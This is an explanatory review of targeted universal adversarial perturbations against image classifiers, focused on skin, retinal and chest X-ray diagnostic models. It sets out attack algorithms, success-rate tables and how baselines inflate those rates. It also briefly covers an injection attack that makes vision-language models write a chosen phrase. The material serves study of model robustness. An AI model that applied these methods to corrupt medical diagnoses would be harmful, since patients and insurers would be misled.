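# Targeted universal adversarial attacks on image classifiers: success rates, baselines and random-perturbation controls

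## Background: image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and three diagnostic tasks

A targeted universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern of small pixel changes that, when added to almost any image, makes an image classifier output a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. It belongs to a wider family of attacks that slightly alter a machine-learning model's input to make its output wrong. Much of the interest in targeted universal perturbations is medical. Neural networks can diagnose diseases from skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays with high accuracy. A pattern that made a network label every chest X-ray as pneumonia, or every melanoma as a harmless mole, could be used to commit insurance fraud or hide a disease.

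Researchers measure the strength of such a pattern by its targeted success rate, the share of perturbed images that the classifier assigns to the target class. How much control a rate of 95% shows depends on how many images the classifier would assign to that class without the perturbation, and how many it would assign there after a random perturbation of the same size. In one of the skin-lesion experiments below, roughly two thirds of the images already had the target label before any attack.

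### What an image classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers. The medical images discussed here are colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each holds 268,203 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. Each number is usually coded as a level from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. The label of an image x, written C(x), is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers rescale their scores to be positive and add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities.

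Nearly all the medical experiments used convolutional neural networks, which pass small numerical filters across the image in many layers. The numbers in those filters, called weights, are set during training using a loss, which measures how badly the classifier's scores fit a given label. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score for that label. If a classifier gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.90 for pneumonia and 0.10 for normal, the loss is about 0.11 for the label "pneumonia" and about 2.30 for "normal".

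During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the pixels. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each of the 268,203 values increased slightly. An entry of 0.002 means that raising that value by one brightness level increases the loss by only about 0.002. But an attacker can change every pixel at once, so these small effects can add up.

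### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that small changes to an image can make a deep network give it a chosen wrong label. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, measured by its Euclidean length, for which C(x + r) = l while every pixel stayed within its valid range. Finding the exact solution is usually infeasible, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. This worked on every sample they tried. In their best-known example, AlexNet labels a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after they are altered. The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two levels out of 255.

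The change r is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image x + r is an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Researchers had found them for the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theory paper, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

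A single gradient computation is often enough to change a classifier's prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. With a step equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, they changed GoogLeNet's prediction for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

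These perturbations are all image-specific. The pattern that makes AlexNet label a school bus as an ostrich won't necessarily do the same for a picture of a temple. A universal perturbation is a single pattern used for all images. To alter 540 chest X-rays with image-specific perturbations, an attacker has to solve a separate problem for each one, with access to both the image and the model. With a universal perturbation, the attacker solves one problem beforehand and then only has to add the resulting pattern to each X-ray.

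Perturbations also differ in their aim. A non-targeted perturbation only has to change the classifier's output to any other class, while a targeted one has to change it to a chosen target class. For example, suppose a classifier with four classes correctly labels a retinal scan as diabetic swelling. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the output changes to any of the other three classes, but an attack with the target class "normal" succeeds only if the output changes to "normal". In the formulas for the one-step method in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the two versions differ in the sign of the step. The non-targeted version steps towards a higher loss for the true label, and the targeted version steps towards a lower loss for the target label.

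With only two classes, targeted and non-targeted attacks on a single image are the same, because the only wrong label is the other class. They still differ for universal perturbations. A perfect non-targeted perturbation would have to push normal X-rays into "pneumonia" and pneumonia X-rays into "normal", whereas a targeted one pushes every image toward the same label.

Attacks also differ in what information they require. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses the model's outputs instead, or builds the perturbation on a different model in the hope that it also works on the target. NIST defines white-box attacks more narrowly, requiring full knowledge of the training data as well, and calls the many intermediate cases "gray-box". It studies white-box attacks despite their strong assumptions because they test a system against the worst case.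 The success rates at the centre of the medical debate come from white-box attacks.

### The discovery of universal perturbations

That one pattern could work for nearly all images came as a surprise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a preprint that appeared at a major computer-vision conference in 2017, asked for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

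- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, where ‖v‖ is a norm, a measure of the pattern's overall size, and ξ is the largest size allowed;
- C(x + v) ≠ C(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, for an image x drawn from the natural images in question.

They built each pattern from 10,000 training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, making a small correction whenever the pattern failed to change an image's predicted class. They then added each pattern to 50,000 validation images that had not been used to build it. No pixel value could change by more than 10 levels out of 255. The fooling rate, meaning the share of images whose predicted class changed, was 77.8% for VGG-19, 78.3% for VGG-16, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 93.3% for CaffeNet and 93.7% for VGG-F. Random patterns changed far fewer predictions. The rates were almost the same on the 10,000 training images as on the validation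 images, so the patterns had not simply fitted the images used to build them. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

These attacks were all non-targeted. Even so, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most images ended up in a handful of "dominant" labels rather than scattered across the 1,000 classes. These labels emerged from the computation without anyone choosing them. Moving most images into a few classes is already partway to a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the class in advance.

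Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, adapted the 2016 procedure to generate targeted perturbations. One earlier targeted method needed a generative network that took a lot of computation, and another produced a visible patch. Hirano and Takemoto's perturbations were almost imperceptible, though somewhat easier to see on whitish images. On ImageNet networks, with "golf ball", "broccoli" and "stone wall" as target classes, the perturbations worked on most test images once they were large enough, and they worked better for golf balls than for broccoli.

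Later methods have raised non-targeted fooling rates. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports a rate of 97.2% on AlexNet, against 84.3% for the original method in the same comparison. When the perturbation is computed from only 500 images, the rates are 96.1% and 48.7%. *LAMP* (2026) applies universal perturbations beyond classifiers, to multimodal models that answer questions about several images at once. It limits the change to each pixel value to 12/255 and counts any incorrect answer as a success.

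In medicine, the most relevant newer work is on pathology. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven large networks pretrained on tissue images, often millions of slides. Most such models are vision transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch instead of sliding local filters across it, as convolutional networks do. One fixed pattern, computed on a model called UNI2-h, cut the accuracy of a tissue classifier built on that model to 12.3%, close to the 11% or so expected from guessing evenly among the nine classes. The pattern was non-targeted, and the wrong answers were not concentrated in any one class. The result is good evidence that universal perturbations still work despite the change of architecture, but much weaker evidence about targeted ones.

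### Three diagnostic tasks

The main evidence on targeted universal perturbations in medicine comes from an older paper, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021). It tested them on three diagnostic classifiers, meaning image classifiers whose output classes are medical findings. Previous attacks on such classifiers had used image-specific perturbations. How to interpret the success rates depends a good deal on the composition of the three datasets.

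The skin images come from a public collection that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, assembled from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. It has 10,015 close-ups, taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that doctors hold against the skin. Hirano and colleagues split them at random into 7,000 training and 3,015 test images. The test images fall into seven very unequal classes:

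| Class | What it is | Test images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | ordinary mole, benign | 2,016 | 66.9% |
| Melanoma | the deadliest type of skin cancer | 335 | 11.1% |
| Benign keratosis | "senile warts", sun spots and similar | 335 | 11.1% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | common cancer that rarely spreads to other organs | 144 | 4.8% |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | early, non-invasive forms of squamous cell carcinoma | 98 | 3.3% |
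| Vascular lesion | angiomas, small bleeds | 48 | 1.6% |
| Dermatofibroma | benign skin growth | 39 | 1.3% |

The retinal images are cross-sections made by optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image tissue in depth. They come from a dataset that Kermany and colleagues published in 2018, with scans of adult patients at five centres in the United States and China. The four classes are abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina (choroidal neovascularization), swelling caused by diabetes (diabetic macular edema), deposits called drusen that mark early macular degeneration, and normal retina. According to *Recent Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Retinal Fluid Segmentation*, students removed unusable scans, four ophthalmologists graded the rest and two senior retinal specialists checked the labels. In the original study, as *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in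 Disease Diagnosis* summarises it, abnormal vessels and diabetic swelling called for urgent referral, drusen for routine referral and a normal scan for observation only. A perturbation targeting the "normal" class would therefore cancel urgent referrals, and one targeting abnormal vessels would create them.

The original retinal classes were very unequal, with 51,390 normal scans and 8,866 with drusen, so Hirano and colleagues drew 1,960 training and 840 test images from each class. They also balanced the two chest X-ray classes, which had 4,273 images with pneumonia and 1,583 without, by drawing 900 training and 270 test images from each.

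### Pretraining on photographs, and how accurate the classifiers were

A few thousand medical images are not many for training a large network from scratch, so the usual approach is transfer learning. Hirano and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, replaced the last layer with one that had seven, four or two outputs, and fine-tuned all the layers on the medical images for 50 passes through the data. They oversampled the skin images during training to compensate for the rare classes. They focused on Inception V3, because two well-known studies of medical image classification had used it, and repeated the work with six other architectures: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, Inception ResNet V2, DenseNet 121 and DenseNet 169.

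| Task | Classes | Test images | Average test accuracy, seven networks | Accuracy of always naming the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7, unbalanced | 3,015 | 87.3% | 66.9% |
| Retinal scans | 4, balanced | 3,360 | 95.8% | 25% |
| Chest X-rays | 2, balanced | 540 | 98.4% | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the class counts, makes the skin classifiers look less impressive. A program that called every lesion a mole would be right two times in three and would miss every melanoma. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns against relying on overall accuracy for this dataset for a similar reason.

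The retinal figure has a different weakness, which comes from how the images are split. A scanner records a stack of slices through the same eye, and adjacent slices look nearly alike. If a researcher splits the data image by image, slices from one patient can land in both the training and the test set. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, tested a small network on the same release of the retinal data that Hirano and colleagues used. It reached 73.8% accuracy with an image-by-image split and 67.1% with patients kept apart. Hirano and colleagues drew their images at random, without duplicates, and mention no separation by patient, so 95.8% probably overstates how well their classifiers would do on new patients. It is hard to say by how much, since their networks were much larger. The skin collection carries a similar risk, because it includes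 several photographs of some lesions at different magnifications and angles.

The same overlap could inflate the attacks' measured success rates. Hirano and colleagues computed their perturbations from the training images and measured success on the test images. If a test image is nearly a copy of a training image, success on it is only weak evidence that the perturbation would work on a patient whose images were not used to compute it.

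## How a targeted universal perturbation is computed

An attacker who wants a targeted universal perturbation starts with a classifier C, a set of N images, a target class y and a budget ξ, which is the largest size the pattern may have. The problem is to find the one pattern v that maximises

r(v) = (number of images x in the set with C(x + v) = y) / N, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

Here r(v) is the targeted success rate on the attacker's own images, as opposed to the test images.

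The rate r(v) is hard to maximise directly because it changes in jumps. A tiny change to one entry of v normally changes no image's label, so r(v) stays the same and its gradient is zero. The loss for the target label does respond to tiny changes, so all the methods below follow the gradient of a loss of this kind, on the assumption that a lower loss will bring more images into the target class. An attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs has to search by trial instead. None of these methods guarantees the best possible pattern, so a published success rate is a lower bound on what a better search could reach with the same budget.

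### The iterative method of Hirano and Takemoto

Hirano and Takemoto kept the image-by-image structure of the 2016 procedure for non-targeted patterns. They changed the test, which now asks whether the image is in the target class, and the correction, which is now a single gradient step towards that class. The method runs as follows:

1. Set v to zero.
2. Go through the images in random order. If the classifier already assigns x + v to the target class, move on to the next image.
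3. Otherwise, compute the gradient g of the loss for the target label at x + v. The trial step has a fixed length ε and points against the gradient: −ε g/‖g‖ if the budget is a Euclidean length, or −ε times the sign of each entry of g if the budget limits the change to any single pixel value.
4. Add the trial step to x + v and look at the label. If it is still not the target class, discard the step and leave v as it was.
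5. If it is the target class, add the step to v. If v now exceeds the budget, project it, meaning replace it with the nearest pattern that fits. For a Euclidean budget this shrinks v to length ξ, and for a per-pixel budget it cuts every entry back to the range from −ξ to ξ.
6. At the end of the pass, compute r(v) over all the images. Stop if it is 100% or if the number of passes has reached a preset limit. Otherwise start another pass.

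A classifier with two pixels is enough to see this at work. Suppose the pixels have brightness a and b, and the classifier computes the score 3a + 4b − 60. It outputs "pneumonia" if the score is above zero and "normal" otherwise. The target class is "pneumonia", the step length is 2 and the budget is 3, both Euclidean. The loss for "pneumonia" falls fastest in the direction (3, 4), which has length 5, and because the classifier is linear this is true for every image. So every trial step is 2 × (3, 4)/5 = (1.2, 1.6), and it raises the score by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. The first pass over four images goes like this:

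| Image (a, b) | Score with no pattern | Score with current pattern | Score after trial step | Action | Pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 8) | 8 | 8 | none taken | skip | (0, 0) |
| (8, 7) | −8 | −8 | 2 | keep step | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (4, 6) | −24 | −14 | −4 | discard step | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (5, 7) | −17 | −7 | 3 | keep step, project | (1.8, 2.4) |

The last row shows the projection. Adding the step gives (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4, so the method multiplies it by 3/4 to get (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. This pattern raises every score by 15. The image (5, 7) now scores −2 and is "normal" again, so the projection has undone the success that justified keeping the step. At the end of the pass, two of the four images are in the target class, and one of those was there before the attack. Further passes can't improve on this, since no pattern of length 3 can raise the score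 by more than 3 × 5 = 15. The method would run until it reached the pass limit and report 50%.

Because of the test in step 4, an image far from the target class, such as (4, 6) in the example, contributes nothing until steps from other images have moved it close to the boundary. In a deep network, the gradient points in a different direction for each image, so a step that brings one image into the target class may push another out. The method does not check for this when it accepts a step.

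Hirano and Takemoto first tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. They attacked two convolutional networks with about 91% accuracy, using 10,000 training images and at most ten passes over them. They measured the perturbation's size by the norm ratio, which is its norm divided by the average norm of an image in the dataset. The targeted success rate was above 80% at a norm ratio of 5% and reached 100% above a ratio of 10%.

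ImageNet was harder to attack. The attack used 40,000 images, at most five passes and steps of length 0.5. A norm ratio of 6% corresponds to a budget of 3,000, so reaching it required at least 6,000 accepted steps out of a possible 200,000. On 10,000 test images, success rates ranged from about 30% to 75% at a ratio of 6%, and from about 60% to 90% at 8%. Only ten test images belonged to any given target class, and random patterns of the same size succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the attack accounted for nearly all of the success rate.

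The ranges are wide partly because success varied with the target class, as with golf balls and broccoli, and partly because ResNet-50 was easier to attack than VGG-16 or VGG-19. Hirano and Takemoto attribute the gap between the two datasets mainly to the number of classes, since it is harder to make a classifier choose one particular class out of 1,000 than one out of ten.

### Gradient descent on the average loss

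Most later methods drop the image-by-image test and minimise the average loss for the target label over all the images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version. Each update averages the gradients of the losses with respect to v over a batch of 20 images, moves v against that average, and rescales v so that its size equals the budget. Five passes over 20,000 images give 5,000 updates.

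Every image in the batch influences the update, including the distant ones that the iterative method ignores. Processing images in batches is also faster. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CD-UAP* that handling one image at a time wastes the ability of graphics processors to work on many at once.

The choice of loss affects how the images share the budget. The usual logarithmic loss never quite reaches zero, so even an image deep inside the target class keeps a little influence on the pattern. The alternative is a margin loss,

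max(largest score among the other classes − score of the target class, −m),

where the scores are the raw ones, before the classifier rescales them to add up to 1. Once the target class leads by m, this loss is constant and its gradient is zero. The image then stops pulling on v, which leaves the update to the images that are not yet in the class.

The margin loss raised the success rate only slightly. Weng and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 with eight target classes each, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. The average success rate was 78.1% with the margin loss and 76.6% with the usual loss.

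The details of the search can matter more. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, needed strong attacks to test a defence, so they measured several on six undefended networks for photographs, satellite images and pictures of sign language. The best attack, a gradient method designed to avoid vanishing gradients and poor local optima, had an average success rate of 79.0%, while another gradient method averaged 49.7%. Sun and colleagues drew eight target classes at random for each method, so chance may explain some of the 29-point gap, but probably not all of it.

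### Generator networks

An attacker can also train a second neural network to produce the pattern. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, did this before the iterative method existed. Their generator turns 100 random numbers into a pattern with the same dimensions as an image. The attacker scales the pattern to the permitted size, adds it to a batch of images, and passes the result through the classifier. The loss compares the logarithm of the target class's score with that of the highest-scoring other class, and adds a penalty for the pattern's size. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss back through the classifier and the generator, but updates only the generator's weights. Because the generator doesn't take an image as input, the pattern it produces has to work on all of them. Once trained, the generator can produce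 many different patterns from different random numbers.

Hayes and Danezis had already reported ImageNet results for this approach, with the same three target classes that Hirano and Takemoto used. The success rates at a norm ratio of 4% ranged from 44.7%, for "stone wall" on VGG-19, to 73.4%, for "golf ball" on ResNet-152. Hirano and Takemoto therefore overstated their objection when they ruled the approach out for ImageNet because of the computation it requires. It did require more computation, with 150 passes over 40,000 images against a maximum of five for the iterative method.

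With the generator, as with the other method, "golf ball" was an easier target than "broccoli" on every network, and a ResNet was easier to attack than a VGG. This suggests that these differences come from the classes and networks rather than from the search method.

On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as the permitted size of the perturbation grows. They attributed this to differences in how far the network's top score exceeds the target class's score. For some images the top score is barely higher, and a small perturbation is enough to change the classification to the target. For others it is a thousand to ten thousand times higher, and these are the last to change. A success rate measured at a single permitted size is one point on this curve, and on the steep part a small change in that size can change the rate considerably.

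In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 10,000 ImageNet images, allowing it to change each pixel value by at most 10 levels. They wanted patterns that would work on more than one network. Since different networks have similar first layers, they added a second term to the loss that rewards strong activity in the classifier's first layer. The success rate averaged 66.57% over ten target classes, compared with the 52.0% that Poursaeed and colleagues (2018) reported for an earlier generator. Hashemi and colleagues picked their ten classes at random, and the two they give as examples, "hen" at 74.65% and "soccer ball" at 76.75%, were both well above the average. So the choice of classes could account for part of the improvement.

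Generators have not beaten plain gradient descent at targeted attacks on a known network. In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, generators averaged between 69.0% and 71.9% success depending on the loss, several points below gradient descent. They fell short even though they took each image as input and could tailor the pattern to it, which means they were not strictly producing one fixed pattern. Sun and colleagues found a similar ordering, with 63.2% for a generator and 79.0% for the best gradient method.

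### Moving only some of the classes

A pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to the same class is easy to notice. If a clinic's system suddenly labelled every skin lesion a harmless mole, someone would look into it. An attacker might prefer a pattern that is added to every image but changes only the diagnoses of melanomas.

Zhang and colleagues computed what they call class-discriminative perturbations, which make a classifier mislabel images from a chosen group of classes, without specifying the wrong labels. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with five of the ten classes chosen, a ResNet-20's accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on those five and by 10 points on the rest.

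*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a pattern that moves one source class into one target class, for example photographs of wigs into "lab coat". Computing the pattern from source-class images alone doesn't limit its effect to that class. Patterns computed this way also moved 74.5% of the other ImageNet images and 98.7% of the other CIFAR-10 images into the target class.

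So the attacker has to penalise the side effects explicitly. The loss becomes

L = L(source) + α L(others),

where L(source) pushes the source class towards the target class and L(others) rewards the classifier for keeping its original answer on everything else. Half of each batch comes from the source class and half from the other classes. Without that balance a single class among 1,000 would have almost no say in the update. The source term also stops counting once the target class leads by a set margin, so that it can't overwhelm the other term.

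The number α sets the trade-off between the attack and its side effects. In a test on ImageNet, Benz and colleagues got the following rates:

| α | Source images moved into the target class | Other images moved into the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% |

The main results use α = 1. Over ten pairs of classes on ImageNet, with a limit of 15 levels per pixel value, the patterns moved about 75% of the source images and 16% of the others. The source figure for any one pair is rough because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each image changes it by two percentage points. The separation was clearest for German traffic signs, which look much the same across photographs. One pattern moved every image of its source sign and under 2% of the rest. Moving three source classes into one target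 class was harder. On ImageNet, the rates for VGG-16 were 69.5% for the sources and 27.8% for the others.

Neither group tested medical images. The ImageNet figures suggest that a pattern aimed only at melanomas would have noticeable side effects. But results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a poor guide to a classifier with seven, and the traffic-sign results show that the outcome depends heavily on the images.

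### How the rates have changed

Most of these figures are several years old. The table puts the main ImageNet results in order of date, leaving out the source-specific patterns, and adds a 2025 attack by Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*:

| Source | Method | Budget | Target classes | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Danezis, 2017 | generator | norm ratio 4% | 3 | 45–73% |
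| Hirano and Takemoto, 2020 | iterative | norm ratio 6% | 3 | about 30–75% |
| Hirano and Takemoto, 2020 | iterative | norm ratio 8% | 3 | about 60–90% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 2021 | generator | 10 levels per value | 10 | 66.6% on average |
| Weng and colleagues, 2023 | gradient descent | 10 levels per value | 8 | 78.1% on average |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | gradient descent on a different model | 32 levels per value | 1 | 67.1% on average |

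Some budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole pattern and others limit the change to each value, so they can only be compared roughly. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a pattern that changed every one of them by the full 10 levels would have a Euclidean length of about 3,880, or 7.7% of the average image in the Hirano and Takemoto experiments. By this conversion, the 2023 experiments that reached 78.1% and the 2020 experiments that reached 60–90% used budgets of similar size, so white-box attacks on convolutional networks don't seem to have become much stronger between those years. The 2025 tests by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this, as their best method reached 72.2% on ResNet-50, 80.6% on VGG-19 and 64.0% on GoogLeNet.

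Attackers now need less access than they used to. Xu and colleagues computed their pattern without the attacked network or its training images. They used CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with text, and a public set of photographs from other classes. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and gives similar lists to pictures and phrases that go together. The attack measures how adding the pattern shifts a picture's list, and adjusts the pattern until the shift points from the list for the words describing the picture towards the list for the words naming the target class. Before each update, it also randomly rotates, rescales and partly covers the perturbed pictures so that the pattern does not depend too closely on the peculiarities of one model.

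With "hen" as the target class, this one pattern had an average success rate of 67.1% across 23 ImageNet networks. It worked best on the MobileNet family, at 85.1%. It was less effective on newer architectures, averaging 63.4% on vision transformers and 40.8% on Swin, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. On CIFAR-10, where "ship" was the target, the average was 96.5%.

These are the strongest recent targeted results on a broad range of image classifiers, but they use a budget of 32 levels, more than three times the usual 10. A smaller budget lowers the success rate, from 96.3% at 32 levels to 71.1% at 16 on CIFAR-10.

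*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that separates AI-generated pictures from real ones. The attack could alter only a band of each picture, but a single pattern still made the classifier label about 35% of the AI-generated pictures as real.

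## What the success rate counts and what its baseline is

The ImageNet success rates above need almost no correction, because so few images have the target label before the attack. A rate of 78% means that the pattern switched about 78% of the images to the target label. The diagnostic classifiers have far fewer classes, and some are large. The VGG networks label about 72% of the skin-lesion test images as moles even when the only perturbation is random noise. If moles were the target, a success rate of 78% could mean that the attack switched as few as a fifth of the other images.

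### Targeted success rate and fooling rate

On N test images, with a pattern v and a target class y as before, the targeted success rate is

R = (number of images x with C(x + v) = y) / N,

and the fooling rate is

F = (number of images x with C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) / N.

R depends only on the labels after the attack, and F only on whether the labels changed. With two classes of equal size, the two rates can differ widely for the same attack. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 270 chest X-rays as normal and 270 as pneumonia, and a pattern then makes it label all 540 as pneumonia. R is 100%, but F is only 50% because the 270 pneumonia images kept their label. For a perfect non-targeted pattern, which swaps the two labels, F is 100% and R is 50%, the same as before the attack.

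Something close to the first case happened when Hirano and colleagues tested non-targeted patterns on their X-ray classifiers. The fooling rate was 49.8% for VGG16 and 49.3% for VGG19, against 68% to 82% for the other five networks. VGG16 labelled most of the images as pneumonia, and VGG19 labelled most of them as normal. When a pattern sends nearly every image to one of two equally sized classes, the fooling rate can't be far from 50%. Hirano and colleagues recognise this, but they also describe the VGG networks as relatively robust overall, which the X-ray results don't support. Under targeted attack, VGG19 had success rates of 97.6% for "normal" and 95.2% for "pneumonia", both among the highest of the seven networks.

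Authors also use the term "fooling rate" for different quantities. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked two open-source COVID-Net networks, which sort chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They define the fooling rate as the share of images that do not receive their true label, which would count the classifier's own mistakes as successes. Their figures suggest that they instead counted changed labels, as in the formula for F. The smaller network mislabelled 7.4% of the 231 test images with no attack, yet they report a fooling rate of 0.4%, or one image, for a weak random pattern. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, an attack on classifiers of radar images, take only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and measure the share that it then gets wrong.

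These definitions give different rates when the classifier is inaccurate. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 90 and switches 5 of the other 10 from one wrong label to another. The fooling rate is 65% counting changed labels, 70% counting wrong labels and 67% by the radar definition.

The gap between how often an attack changes the output and how often it produces the chosen output is much wider in newer models that answer in free text. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) attacked four vision-language models, which write answers to questions about pictures. To make the models write a chosen phrase, such as a web address, they added noise that did not depend on the picture. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the perturbed version. The answer changed in 66.4% of the pairs. Content related to the chosen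 phrase appeared in 50 pairs, or 0.76%, and the phrase itself in only two. Liu and Lao counted only content missing from the answer to the clean picture, which removes the baseline. A classifier with two classes is the opposite extreme, because its label can only change to the other one.

### From the success rate to the conversion rate

R counts every image that ends up in the target class, including those that were there already. To separate them, sort the test images by their label before the attack. A share b already has the target label. This is the baseline rate. After the attack, a share k of that group still has the target label, and a share c of all the other images has moved into the target class. I.e. k is the retention and c is the conversion rate. Adding the two groups gives

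R = bk + (1 − b)c,

and solving for c gives

c = (R − bk) / (1 − b).

Published results often include R and something close to b, but rarely k. Since k can't be more than 1, though, the conversion rate must satisfy

c ≥ (R − b) / (1 − b).

In the two-pixel example above, the model classified one of the four images as "pneumonia" before the attack and two afterwards. So R is 50% and b is 25%, and the formula gives 25/75, or one third, which is correct because the attack moved one of the three images not already in the target class. The bound is exact here because no image left the target class.

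The same conversion rate can produce very different success rates. The table assumes a classifier without errors and a pattern that converts 80% of the available images and loses none:

| Target class | Baseline rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.1% | 80.0% |
| One of ten CIFAR-10 classes | 10% | 82.0% |
| Melanoma, in the skin test set | 11.1% | 82.2% |
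| One of four retinal classes | 25% | 85.0% |
| One of two X-ray classes | 50% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary mole, in the skin test set | 66.9% | 93.4% |

So 93% for moles and 80% for golf balls could describe equally effective attacks.

### What determines the baseline

If a classifier makes no mistakes, b is the target class's share of the test images. Otherwise, b also includes images from other classes that the classifier wrongly puts in the target class, and leaves out target-class images that it misses. Hirano and colleagues say that the success rate has a baseline, which depends on class composition and the network's performance. They put it at about 25% for each retinal class, 50% for each X-ray class, 65% for moles and 10% for melanoma.

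For each individual network they instead report a random control, the success rate of a randomly drawn pattern of the same size. They found these rates almost equal to the baselines, so the calculations below use them for b. The two rates differ slightly for Inception V3, which mislabelled about 13 of the 540 X-rays without any perturbation and so labelled at most 283 as normal. With the random pattern it labelled 285 as normal.

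The classifier's errors can shift the baseline a lot. The skin test set contains 2,016 moles. Under the random control, VGG16 labelled about 2,160 images as moles and Inception ResNet V2 about 1,840, so their baselines on the same images are 71.7% and 61.0%. A success rate of 92% would imply a conversion rate of at least 72% on VGG16 and 79% on Inception ResNet V2.

Class composition can differ between the training and test images of a single study. In the COVID-19 experiments, normal X-rays made up 59% of the training images and 43% of the test images. The random control for the target "normal" on the smaller network was therefore higher on the training images (60.5%) than on the test images (46.3%), at a norm ratio of 1%. With COVID-19 as the target, the test-set control rose from 12.1% at that ratio to 25.1% at a ratio of 2%. At the higher ratio, the noise itself was moving images into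 the class, so the control was no longer a good estimate of the baseline.

### The targeted results on medical images

The main targeted experiment from 2021 covers seven convolutional networks and six target classes. For each diagnostic task, Hirano and colleagues chose the most serious finding as one target and a harmless finding as the other. They used the iterative method, with at most 15 passes over the training images. The norm ratio, based on Euclidean length, was 2% for skin lesions and X-rays and 6% for retinal scans. The table gives the targeted success rates in per cent, harmless targets first, with the random controls in brackets:

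| Network | Skin: mole | Retina: normal | X-ray: normal | Skin: melanoma | Retina: abnormal vessels | X-ray: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 93.3 (65.6) | 84.1 (25.7) | 96.1 (52.8) | 94.4 (12.2) | 95.9 (24.8) | 93.3 (47.2) |
| VGG16 | 89.6 (71.7) | 32.4 (25.4) | 95.6 (50.2) | 40.4 (8.3) | 97.7 (24.9) | 95.0 (49.8) |
| VGG19 | 91.6 (72.1) | 41.2 (25.9) | 97.6 (51.7) | 64.6 (8.7) | 97.5 (24.9) | 95.2 (48.3) |
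| ResNet50 | 97.9 (66.5) | 84.9 (25.8) | 95.7 (53.5) | 92.4 (11.8) | 98.5 (24.5) | 95.2 (46.5) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 92.4 (61.0) | 84.5 (25.6) | 98.3 (53.1) | 97.3 (16.1) | 96.2 (24.7) | 93.9 (46.9) |
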